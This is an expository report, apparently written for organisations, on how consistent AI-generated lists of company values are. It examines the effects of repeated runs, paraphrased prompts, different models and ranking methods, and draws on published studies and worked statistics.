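A change in wording may make little difference in practice. In the self-improvement experiments, GPT-4o replaced about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt at each revision. Stroganov compared answers from before and after 20 of these revisions, and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, did not reliably prefer either answer for any of them. This is only weak evidence that the model's behaviour stayed the same, because two equally good answers can recommend different things.

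### Repeated answer lists from search products

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested plain repetition on a much larger scale, though not with value lists. They sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with the location set to Germany or the United States, and repeated each combination 50 times. They collected 60,000 responses between 11 and 14 July 2026. The questions were in English or German and covered facts, health, science, local matters and products. One question was a request for five robot vacuum cleaners that work well in apartments with pets.

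The researchers compared every pair of answers to the same question from the same product in the same country. The average Jaccard index was 0.60, and the average RBO (at *p* = 0.7) was 0.69. The first items differed in 32% of pairs.

| Product | Median items per list | Jaccard | RBO | Rank-one agreement | Combinations where the first item varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 67% |
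| Gemini | 6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 81% |
| All | 6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 74% |

Only 65 of the 1,200 combinations returned the same list every time, while 315 always had the same first item. The repeats usually took only a few minutes, and answers further apart in time were no less similar, so gradual changes to the products don't explain the variation.

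Although the averages don't show it, RBO varied widely between questions. Differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation, whereas topic, product and country together accounted for less than 5%. Subjectivity was the only feature of a question's content clearly associated with RBO. After adjustment for other features, objective questions scored about 0.22 higher than subjective ones. Responses to the researchers' own questions were also more stable than responses to questions taken from real conversations, so tests that use tidy prompts may overstate stability.

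A request for an organisation's values is fairly subjective, which is a reason to expect less agreement than average. But the coded features together explained only about a fifth of the differences between questions, so an organisation can't use this study to predict how stable the answers to its own request will be, and has to measure that itself.

**Switching products.** The study also measured how much more an answer changes when the user switches from one product to another. For products A and B, the engine penalty is

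½(*s*_AA + *s*_BB) − *s*_AB,

where *s* is the average RBO within or between products. A penalty of zero would mean that switching products changes the answer no more than asking again.

The average penalty was 0.18, and it was positive in 94% of comparisons. To see where it was largest, the researchers ranked the questions by how consistently the product outside each comparison answered them. For the least consistent quarter of questions, the average RBO was 0.54 within products and 0.31 between them, a penalty of 0.23. For the most consistent quarter, the penalty was 0.10. Changing the country had a much smaller effect, at most 0.04 on average for any product.

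Agreement within one product can be misleading. When the researchers asked for three folk sports from Karnataka, a state in India, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer. Perplexity gave the same three sports all 100 times, and Kambala was not among them. Repeating the question on Perplexity alone would not have revealed this difference. A bank could likewise get the same value list from one model 50 times and a different list from another model.

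The study can't isolate the effect of temperature. The products may also search the web, send requests to different versions of a model, or run experiments on their users, all of which could make answers vary. Pairs of ChatGPT answers with the same search query and cited sites still had an average RBO of only 0.82, so search wasn't the whole cause. A model that writes a value list from attached documents could be steadier than these products because it has no search results to vary, but its task is less factual, which could make it less steady.

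### Why fixed categories look steadier

Studies of qualitative coding, in which people or models label passages of text, often report much higher agreement, partly because the researchers fix the possible answers in advance. Agreement is also easy to check in the multiple-choice tests used for *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), where each answer is a single letter. The values in a list can be worded in any way, so the agreement score also depends on the rule for deciding whether two values match.

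Counting the values that both runs left out also raises agreement. The bank's two lists of five share three of seven names. If the model had chosen them from a menu of 85 values, three values would appear on both lists and 78 on neither, so the lists would agree on 81 of 85 decisions, or 95%. The Jaccard index would still be 0.43, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.58.

In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Shahrokhian and colleagues tested how temperature affects labelling with a fixed set of categories. Two copies of a model independently labelled 579 passages from online mathematics lessons with eight codes, such as Greeting and Encouragement, then discussed any differences. The researchers tried six open models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and gave the copies matching or contrasting personalities.

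Higher temperatures reduced immediate agreement in all six models, with odds ratios ranging from 0.59 for the least affected to 0.07 for the most affected. If two copies had agreed immediately on 90% of passages, an odds ratio of 0.59 would reduce that to 84%, and one of 0.07 to 39%. Temperature can therefore have a large effect even when the model only chooses from eight labels.

The final labels matched those of human coders in 82% to 90% of decisions, depending on the model, and raising the temperature slightly reduced accuracy in only two models. However, most codes were rare. The frequencies that Borchers and colleagues report imply that a coder who never assigned any label would have matched the humans about 92% of the time. With so many easy decisions, accuracy was unlikely to reveal a problem, and it can't be measured for value lists, which have no correct answers.

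Jain and colleagues came closer to free listing, since their models described the interview's themes in their own words, at temperature 0.7. Like the unstable lists from the search products, the themes often differed from run to run, even though average kappa was above 0.80 for all three models.

Agreement also varied widely between pairs of runs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, so a researcher with only two runs could have reported either moderate or perfect agreement. The six requests weren't strictly identical, because each prompt contained a different seed number to identify the run. The search study is the better guide to how often free lists change because it used 200 questions rather than a single transcript, although its subject is further from an organisation's values.

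An organisation could make its own lists more stable by asking the model to choose from a menu of values, but a value missing from the menu can then never appear, however important it is to the organisation.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on what the organisation wants to know. According to Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, Schulte and colleagues (2026) had recommended seven or eight runs for tracking whether AI search tools mention a brand or source. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested whether that many runs were also enough to find the leader, the item that a tool puts first most often.

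Eight runs almost always identified the leading item when it was at least 40 percentage points ahead of the next, as it was in about seven combinations out of ten. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%.

Some simple arithmetic shows why extra runs help so little in a close contest. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be how often the top two items come first, and let *d* be the gap between them. Score each run as 1 if the leader comes first, −1 if the runner-up does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is *d*, with a variance of *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *d*². For a 95% chance that the leader is ahead in the sample, the number of runs must be roughly

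*n* ≈ 2.7 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *d*²) / *d*².

If Integrity comes first 60% of the time and Accountability 30%, this gives about 24 runs. If the figures are 35% and 30%, it gives about 700. At that point, reporting both frequencies, as Busch-Geertsema and colleagues advise, makes more sense than running the model until one value is clearly ahead. They also cite Sielinski (2026), who concluded that no fixed number of runs suits every question.

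Estimating overall agreement takes fewer runs. With eight runs, the error in a combination's average RBO was below about 0.15 in nine cases out of ten, and with 25 it was below about 0.08. Going from three runs to six divides the standard error by √2, a reduction of 29%. Jain and colleagues justify their use of six runs by incorrectly giving the reduction in variability as 41%.

Estimating how often a model includes a value takes more runs than most people would expect. If a value appears in four of eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true inclusion frequency is 22% to 78%. If it appears in 25 of 50, the interval narrows to 37% to 63%, which still doesn't show whether the model would include it more than half the time.

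## Changing the wording of the request

Only a strict paraphrase, which changes the words but keeps the question, can show that a list depends on wording that shouldn't matter. For example, one manager at a bank might ask a model for "the bank's core values", and another for "the values that should guide the bank". The first manager is asking what the bank's values are and the second what they should be, so if the lists differ, the model may have answered two different questions.

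The table sorts some common changes, with invented examples.

| Change | Example | Same question? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | "List the bank's core values" becomes "What are the bank's core values?" | Yes |
| Role | "You are a compliance officer" | No, it favours one department's concerns |
| Number | "Give ten values" | No, it fixes the length |
| Example | "Values such as integrity" | No, it supplies part of the answer |
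| Output format | "Use one word per value" | Only if every likely value fits the format |
| Scope | "Values that any bank could adopt" | No, it leaves out whatever is particular to this bank |

### Roles, formats, numbers and scope

Some changes in wording can have large effects on lists of ideas. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on every model. The plain request produced 58 ideas on average. Adding one example reduced this to 50, and telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet reduced it to 20.

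One format rule banned titles and colons. The models obeyed it almost perfectly, but it also made them repeat themselves more, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points.

Prompts explained 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, compared with 51% for the choice of model and 34% for differences between runs. The prompt's share looks small because the models differed so much, with averages ranging from 11 ideas to 158. For an organisation that has already chosen its model, the prompt's effect on that model is more relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, averaged 45 ideas with the plain request (standard deviation 7) and 15 with the creative role (standard deviation 2).

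Requesting different numbers of values limits how high the Jaccard index between the lists can be. If one prompt asks for five values and another asks for ten, the index can't exceed 0.5, even if the longer list contains every value in the shorter one. Dividing the number of shared values by the length of the shorter list gives 1 in that case, so it is the better measure when the lengths differ by design.

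The number of values requested may also affect which come first. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had small models write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about moral dilemmas and social questions, starting with those that reflected the values they most preferred. GPT-4o then labelled each argument with the values behind it. The preferences inferred from ten and twenty arguments agreed more with each other than with those inferred from five. The study measured the models' own preferences, but a model's list of a bank's top five values could similarly differ from the first five in its list of the bank's top twenty.

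An early observation dates from 2024, when SF Magazine, a publication for finance professionals, compared the published mission statements of 22 large American companies with new ones by ChatGPT. The commands it printed gave little more than the company's name and a word or two about style, such as "short memorable". ChatGPT's statements for Disney and Boeing both contained the phrase "With a focus on sustainability and social responsibility" and continued in nearly the same words. The writers found that the output stayed generic until they changed the command, for example by asking for something "interesting and unique".

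They didn't report repeated runs or a controlled comparison of commands, so the improvement could be partly due to chance. About 54% of the 200 business professionals in the magazine's survey preferred the ChatGPT versions despite the generic text, which suggests that whether people like a statement is a poor test of whether it describes their company.

### What PROTECT's prompt asks for

Mittal and colleagues published the prompts behind PROTECT's 21 workplace values. Their main prompt tells GPT-4 to act as an expert in organisational psychology and asks for values that support compliance with security policy. It also tells the model to consider other factors in a company's success, including an innovative culture, a peaceful environment, maximum profit and the handling of private data.

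Both published requests for values mention innovation, peace and profit, and the final list includes Innovation and Calmness. The wording may have led to these two values, but there is no version of the request without these words for comparison. GPT-4 might have written Innovation anyway, since it is a common corporate value. Calmness may instead come from Rokeach's value survey, one of the seeds, which includes inner harmony. Profit didn't become a value, possibly because the prompt asks for names that describe how well an employee behaves.

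The definitions are better evidence that the wording had an effect. The prompt requires every description to explain the value's impact on security, and ten of the 21 final definitions, including those of Resilience and Communication, contain the word "security". GPT-4 wrote the final definitions in response to a later prompt that doesn't mention security, so the emphasis most likely carried over from the earlier answers.

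Other instructions restrict the form of the list. The prompt forbids combined values and discourages "and" or "or" in names, so a model that would have written "Honesty and integrity" has to list two values or drop one. It also calls for every important value, even if some are similar, which encourages near-duplicates such as Privacy and Confidentiality. The later prompt calls for one word per cluster. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed managers about the finished list, some suggested adding "Organizational Vision and Purpose", a name that these rules exclude. "Customer focus" would also break the one-word rule, which may partly explain why the list has no separate value for customers.

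Finally, the prompt asks for a general taxonomy that any organisation could use, which suited the researchers' purpose. But a bank that reused the prompt with its own documents attached would be asking GPT-4 both to describe the bank and to write something that fits every organisation.

To find out whether the mentions of innovation matter, a researcher would have to remove all of them, keep everything else, and run both versions repeatedly. For inclusion frequencies *p*₁ and *p*₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly

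*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs of each version. If Innovation appeared in 60% of lists without the mentions and 90% with them, that would be about 29. Even a perfect repeat of the original has an obstacle, because the published prompt includes two lines that seem to be left over from another task, one of them about explaining a concept in layman's terms. Readers have to guess whether GPT-4 received them.

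### How much a paraphrase changes

None of the available studies tests paraphrases of a request for an organisation's values. The closest test comparing lists concerns product recommendations. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), lists from repeats of an identical prompt overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.50 to 0.61. Swapping synonyms or restructuring the sentence lowered the index to 0.29, and adding constraints, such as a region, lowered it to 0.14. Adding constraints changes the question, so a drop is expected, but cosmetic changes alone roughly halved the agreement. These systems look up information before answering, so new wording may lead them to different pages.

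*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) concludes that lists of brands from AI search tools are generally robust to paraphrasing. For Gemini, the Jaccard index between the lists for the original and reworded questions was roughly 0.4 to 0.7 in most industries. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured 0.60 for Gemini when they changed nothing, so much of the variation could have come from sampling. The two studies used different questions, though, so the difference between their figures wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording.

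Averages across models can hide large changes in a single model. In the plastic-bottle study, reordering the instructions or adding spelling mistakes left the average number of ideas across models within three of the original 58. But for the Qwen 3 235B model, reordering cut the average from 66 to 23, and spelling mistakes raised it to 114. The study ran each prompt 100 times, so sampling variation is unlikely to explain these differences. The study's "phrasing change" is harder to interpret because it also asked for ideas "beyond typical uses", so it wasn't a pure paraphrase.

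Paraphrasing can also have a large effect on models that grade answers. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a language model write four rewordings of each grading prompt. People who compared the versions gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for setting the same task. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters. Agreement was 0.89 when an identical prompt was repeated near temperature 0. Across different wordings, it averaged 0.40 by one of the paper's calculations and 0.24 by another. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded prompts reached 0.80.

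Some of these rewordings weren't quite equivalent. One version uses "understandable" as the test for a reply, while another uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. But this difference can't explain why people handled the rewordings so much better than the models did. At a temperature of 0.7, repeats of an identical prompt scored only 0.39, so rewording changed a nearly deterministic judge's answers about as much as ordinary sampling did. An organisation that already samples at such a temperature might notice little extra change from a paraphrase.

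Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) come closer to the subject of values in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, though their survey questions had fixed answers. They asked 12 models ten questions under 30 system prompts, which varied the tone and the description of the respondent. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across wordings to the standard deviation across repeats, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases wording and chance together were larger than the typical difference between models.

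This probably overstates the problem. The standard deviations of independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two of 0.6 make 0.85, not 1.2. GPT-4o also seems to have answered each wording only once at its default temperature. If so, its variation across wordings already included sampling noise, so the ratio counted some of the noise twice.

The model AceGPT sometimes refused to answer a question about how important God is, so the researchers first asked about "the role of God" instead. That version hid the refusals and was the least reliable of the ten questions. When the researchers restored the original wording, the median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95 and the refusals reappeared. Anyone who rewords a request for values until the model answers should therefore record the versions that failed.

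### When the scoring causes the difference

Part of the sensitivity that researchers measure comes from their scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the Gemma-2 model's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under a rigid scoring method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper gives the new range as 0.17, but 12 scores with that range can't have a standard deviation below about 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

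On mathematics problems, where the rule-based scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, it gave results about as stable as those from a language model scorer. On other tasks, much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from scorers that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form.

Exact name matching can make value lists look less stable than they are because it counts synonyms as changes. It makes sense to compare the lists under both a strict and a loose matching rule before attributing the differences to the prompt.

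One limit of the argument is that value lists, unlike benchmark questions, have no correct answers for a judge to check against. Even when human annotators did the checking, only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates, so the wording made a real difference to some of the others. If a language model does the matching, its own prompt can also influence the result, as the experiments by Subasic and colleagues suggest. That prompt should stay the same throughout a comparison.

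### Asking for a ranking

Different ways of obtaining a ranking from a model can give different results. The simplest is to use the order in which the model mentions the values, but that order may not reflect importance if the request didn't ask for a ranking. Even with explicit instructions, the order may not be a reliable ranking. Nair and Wang compared the order of arguments with the models' choices between two actions and found that the two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Each action was linked to several values, so the choices measured the models' preferences indirectly, which may explain some of the disagreement.

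Scores are easy to request but often tie, and a change in wording can shift all of them together. Suppose one wording gives Integrity 9, Accountability 8 and Honesty 7, and another gives 8, 7 and 6. Every score drops by one, but the order stays the same. Asking the model for a ranking instead avoids such shifts, though its early choices can still affect everything it ranks below them.

Pairwise choice asks which of two values matters more and repeats this for every pair. Ten values make 45 pairs, and PROTECT's 21 make 210. The answers can also form a loop, with Integrity above Accountability, Accountability above Honesty, and Honesty above Integrity. A common solution is to give each value a strength *θ* and choose the strengths that best fit all the answers, using

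P(A beats B) = exp(*θ*_A) / (exp(*θ*_A) + exp(*θ*_B)).

If Integrity beats Accountability in 60% of their comparisons, the gap between their strengths is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. When the gap is small, the order could easily reverse, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare entities, notes that minor rewordings can flip a pairwise preference. It also checks whether models do as well when the question asks for the smaller item instead of the larger. The bank could use the same check by asking separately which of two values matters more and which matters less, then treating inconsistent answers as a tie.

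*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) has the best direct comparison of scores and rankings. For each value in Schwartz's theory, several models rated 10,000 texts from −10 to 10 on how strongly they expressed the value. The paper compares these scores with ones derived from rankings, in which the models mostly compared two texts at a time.

| Measure | Direct scores | Ranking-based scores |
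| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance across models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Rate at which scores changed sign between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average change under a paraphrase | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with existing labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |

Ranking did better throughout, but it reduced variance much less across paraphrases (36%) than across models (83%). Some of the improvement may come from averaging, because a ranking-based score pools several comparisons, while a direct score can come from a single answer. Most importantly, the models rated existing texts. They didn't generate value lists or decide which values matter most to an organisation. The results are a good reason to try pairwise comparisons, but a bank would still have to test whether its own ranking became more stable.

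### Testing the effect of a paraphrase

Testing the effect of wording requires several paraphrases and several runs of each. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of the alien creatures that models invent, used five handwritten paraphrases, with changes such as "picture" for "imagine" and "organism" for "creature". Each model answered each paraphrase ten times. The rank correlation between the models' scores under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. According to the paper, sampling noise may have lowered the correlations.

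The bank could start with five versions of its request and ask a few employees whether they would answer them all the same way. A high similarity score from a computer program can't replace this check, because prompts in the grading study with similarity scores of 0.92 to 0.95 produced agreement ranging from 0 to 0.7.

Ten runs of each version give 50 lists. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of lists, 225 share a wording and 1,000 don't. The effect of the wording is

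average agreement within wordings − average agreement between wordings.

A result near zero means that rewording the request changes the list no more than repeating it does. In the recommendation study, the difference was between 0.21 and 0.32 for cosmetic paraphrases. To check whether its own result could be due to chance, the bank can shuffle the wording labels among the 50 lists a few thousand times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. The bank could also add one request that deliberately changes the question, such as a request for values that any bank could adopt, and compare its effect with that of rewording.

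The same data show which values depend on the wording. Suppose Honesty appears in 90%, 80%, 30%, 70% and 80% of the lists from the five versions. The standard deviation is 23 percentage points, while sampling alone would produce about 14. A spread this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the bank should reread the third version to check whether its meaning differs from the others. If the bank has checked twenty values, one such result is weak evidence, because about one value in twenty would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

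For a fixed number of requests, more wordings are usually worth more than more runs. If *b* is the standard deviation between wordings after removing sampling noise, and *w* is the standard deviation between runs of the same wording, then with *k* wordings and *n* runs of each, the standard error of the overall inclusion frequency is

√(*b*²/*k* + *w*²/(*kn*)).

In the Honesty example, *b* is about 0.19 and *w* about 0.43. Fifty requests could be divided as follows:

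| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 20 points |
| 5 | 10 | 10 points |
| 10 | 5 | 9 points |
| 50 | 1 | 7 points |

Fifty wordings with one run each would give the most precise average, but the bank couldn't distinguish the effect of wording from ordinary sampling variation. Ten wordings with five runs each is a reasonable compromise if the bank can write ten versions of the request that mean the same thing.

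## Changing the model

If a bank sends the same request to two models and gets different value lists, the difference may come from the models or from variation between runs of the same model. No available study separates these two causes for lists of an organisation's values. The closest evidence concerns principles that models derive from people's choices between answers.

### Deriving principles from choices

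Developers usually write a constitution first and then use it to grade a model's answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the grades instead. Their data consist of pairs of answers, with a record of which one a person preferred. At a bank, for example, an employee might compare two replies to a complaint and pick the better one. The method looks for a list *c* of at most *n* principles that lets a model *M* reproduce as many of these choices as possible:

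maximise agreement(*p*_o, *p*_M(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*,

where *p*_o stands for the original choices and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices the model makes when it follows *c*. There are five steps:

1. **Generate.** A model sees one pair and the preferred answer, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** A program converts the principles into vectors and groups similar ones.
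3. **Sample.** The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. **Test.** A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and either votes for an answer or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program compares the votes with the original choices.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

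The third step is designed to pick one wording from each group at random, so a second run could keep a different wording, which might do better or worse in the test. Findeis and colleagues describe the resulting constitution as a "non-unique" compression of the data, meaning that other lists could summarise the same choices.

The same constitution may work with one model and fail with another. In one experiment, researchers reversed the human choices in a standard dataset, so that the less popular answer in each pair counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of these reversed choices without a constitution, and with 66% when it followed one derived from 65 other pairs. With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing.

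### Two models, two constitutions

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran this method with several models in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. On PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences in conversations with chatbots, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each derived a constitution from the same 800 training comparisons, then predicted 400 choices not used in the derivation. DeepSeek got 65.7% right and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%, a difference of about one choice.

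The paper prints the first ten principles from each constitution. Some of them, in condensed form, are:

| DeepSeek v3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- |
| Expresses understanding of the user's concern | Invites the user to say more |
| Follows the instructed format precisely | Gives practical advice on managing cash flow |
| Includes personal fulfilment as a goal | Avoids mentioning earlier recipe failures |
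| Gives more detailed meal descriptions | Gives more detailed cleaning steps |

No principle appears in both sets of ten. A loose matching rule might pair the two in the last row, since both reward detail, but most of the others have no obvious counterpart.

Different lists can predict the same choices because the features of good answers often occur together. Suppose that in every pair the bank's employees compared, they preferred the reply that was both more open about fees and more polite. If one model listed Transparency and another listed Courtesy, both lists would predict every choice. Their predictions would differ only in cases missing from the data, such as a polite reply that hides a fee, so the bank can't choose between the lists by predictive accuracy alone.

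The model that applies the constitution also affects the score. Clifford and colleagues point out that this model can fill gaps in the constitution with its own preferences. When they decided each comparison by a simple majority vote across the principles, DeepSeek's constitution scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's scored 60.8%. With 400 test comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but it raises the possibility that the near-tie came partly from the models applying the constitutions.

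The comparison doesn't separate differences between the models from variation between runs. It uses one run per model, and the researchers chose this pair of runs because their accuracies were so close. They set the temperature to 0, but the method still picks principles from the clusters at random. Many of the resulting principles apply to almost no comparisons. The rule about cash flow probably came from a single conversation, so a second run of GPT-4o-mini might well have replaced it. Each model also proposed the principles, voted on them and made the final predictions, so the constitutions could differ because of the voting as well as the writing.

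The study does measure both kinds of variation in how models apply principles. Six models voted on the same 60 principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time. When one model repeated the task, it agreed with its earlier vote 80.5% of the time. Disagreement was therefore 27.8% between models and 19.5% when a single model repeated the task, or about 70% as much. Clifford and colleagues also had the models rewrite weak principles to make them clearer, using examples of where each had failed, but agreement between models rose only to 73.0%.

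### Evidence that models converge

Other researchers argue that models are too similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model tested, at temperature 1. Its main results cover 25 models. The researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured the cosine similarity between them.

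When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A motto is closer to a statement of values than most of the other requested texts, but these two models come from the same family and may share much of their training.

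For comparison, the paper reports that randomly paired answers had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too weak because random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they share no topic, format or vocabulary. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

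Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They identified different ideas both by asking a language model to label them and by clustering the vectors. Their data came from 43 of the original study's models.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
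| --- | --- | --- |
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas | not given | 61% |

The last figure comes from the original study's test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. It is still two to three times the stricter baseline, so part of the effect remains. However, neither study includes human answers for comparison, so neither can show whether models vary less than people do. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

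The two papers also differ on the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the answers from the 43 models, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest were spread over many other comparisons. In a newer set of 15 models, 80% of answers used a river. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tested, so this example makes models look more alike than most topics would.

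### How models can sound alike and list different values

The stricter baseline has medians of 0.70 and 0.72, about the same as the lower similarities between models in the original study. A score of 0.75 between two models' value lists would therefore be weak evidence that the lists contain the same values.

The metaphors also suggest that almost every model could include one very common value and then choose differently among the less common ones. Suppose one model gives the bank Integrity, Accountability, Transparency, Innovation and Respect, while another gives Integrity, Accountability, Privacy, Prudence and Service. Both lists start with the same two values, so rank-one agreement is 1, and their definitions probably use the same corporate vocabulary. The lists share only two of eight distinct values, for a Jaccard index of 0.25, although a manager who read only the opening lines would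 think the models agreed.

This example is invented, and neither study of metaphors and mottos tested requests for an organisation's values. The large study of search products did compare lists, and found that changing the product altered the lists more than repetition did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether prompting could make answers more varied. They wrote five alternative prompts in advance, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the variety of the answers, as measured by their vectors. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas, which counts rare ideas for less than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could easily produce. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify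 also roughly doubled, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

A bank could use such a prompt to find values that the standard request misses. But it would be asking for an unusual list, and an accurate list for a bank may well be conventional.

### Ranking a supplied set of values

In several studies, models rank or rate a fixed set of values. This avoids matching names, but it hides any difference in which values the models would have listed themselves.

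Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, first asked 11 models five differently framed, open-ended questions about what qualities an AI system needs to function well. They coded 547 mentions of such qualities and sorted them into six themes. They then gave the themes and their definitions to 11 models, mostly from the same developers as the first 11, and had each model rank the themes 20 times.

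| Theme | Share of free mentions | Average rank when supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics and Responsibility | 36% | 1.5 |
| Social Good | 7% | 2.1 |
| Performance | 35% | 2.7 |
| Adaptive Capacity | 14% | 4.3 |
| Relational Integration | 7% | 4.5 |
| Agency | 2% | 6.0 |

Social Good came second when the researchers supplied it, but made up only 7% of the free mentions. Mention counts don't directly measure importance, because a broad theme such as Performance covers more separate qualities. Still, the gap shows that models can rank a value highly when someone suggests it, even if they rarely bring it up themselves.

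The study measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Every model ranked Agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals independently, last in every run, so the researchers excluded it from the calculation. For the other five themes, *W* was 0.72 across models. Within models, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 and was mostly above 0.90.

For *m* rankings without ties, *W* corresponds to an average rank correlation between pairs of

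(*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1).

The result is about 0.69 across the 11 models, compared with about 0.89 for a model whose 20 runs have a *W* of 0.90. So for most models, changing the model affected the ranking more than repeating the request did. The real difference is probably larger, because the researchers averaged each model's 20 runs before comparing models, which removed much of the random variation. The models agreed most on which themes belonged in the top three. The differences in rank among those three were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the study gives little support for treating any one of them as every model's first choice.

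Leaving out Agency was sensible. Including it would have raised *W* to about 0.84, even though it doesn't measure how models order the values they do endorse. The same problem affects the part of the study that covers 75 models. Each model rated the themes from 0 to 10 in ten runs, and 376 Americans did the same task once. Lau and colleagues conclude that most models reproduced the human order, although some exaggerated the differences. The average ratings of models and people have a correlation of 0.98 across all six themes, but most of this apparent agreement comes from Agency, which neither group valued much. Without it, the rank correlation among the remaining five themes is only 0.10. For example, people rated Adaptive Capacity highest, while the models placed it fourth.

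In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) had models choose the five most important of 12 values for responsible AI. They ran each prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and shuffled the options. The eight models they analysed in depth all favoured the same five values overall: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, since two random sets of five from 12 would have an average Jaccard index of 0.28.

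But the researchers had started with 23 models and chosen these eight for their consistency. Some of the smaller models they excluded chose values almost at random. The eight also agreed only in their totals over many runs. Privacy appeared in 88% of their runs, and the published percentages imply that between 76% and 88% of runs returned exactly those five values, so a bank that asked only once could easily have received a different set.

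Models that list the same values can still handle conflicts between them differently. When asked which value should give way, WizardLM-2 sometimes put performance ahead of fairness, while the other models generally did the reverse. The Gemini Flash models and Phi-4 expressed no clear preference between fairness and privacy in more than half of their answers. These differences matter if a bank uses the list to settle conflicts between values.

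### When a provider updates or withdraws a model

A bank may not be able to return to the model that generated its list, because the provider may have withdrawn it. Between two rounds of data collection in a study by Schaeffer and colleagues, providers withdrew two of the 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. Every request to them returned a "model not found" error, so the researchers had to compare two versions of a prompt on the remaining 13. This single case doesn't show how often providers withdraw models.

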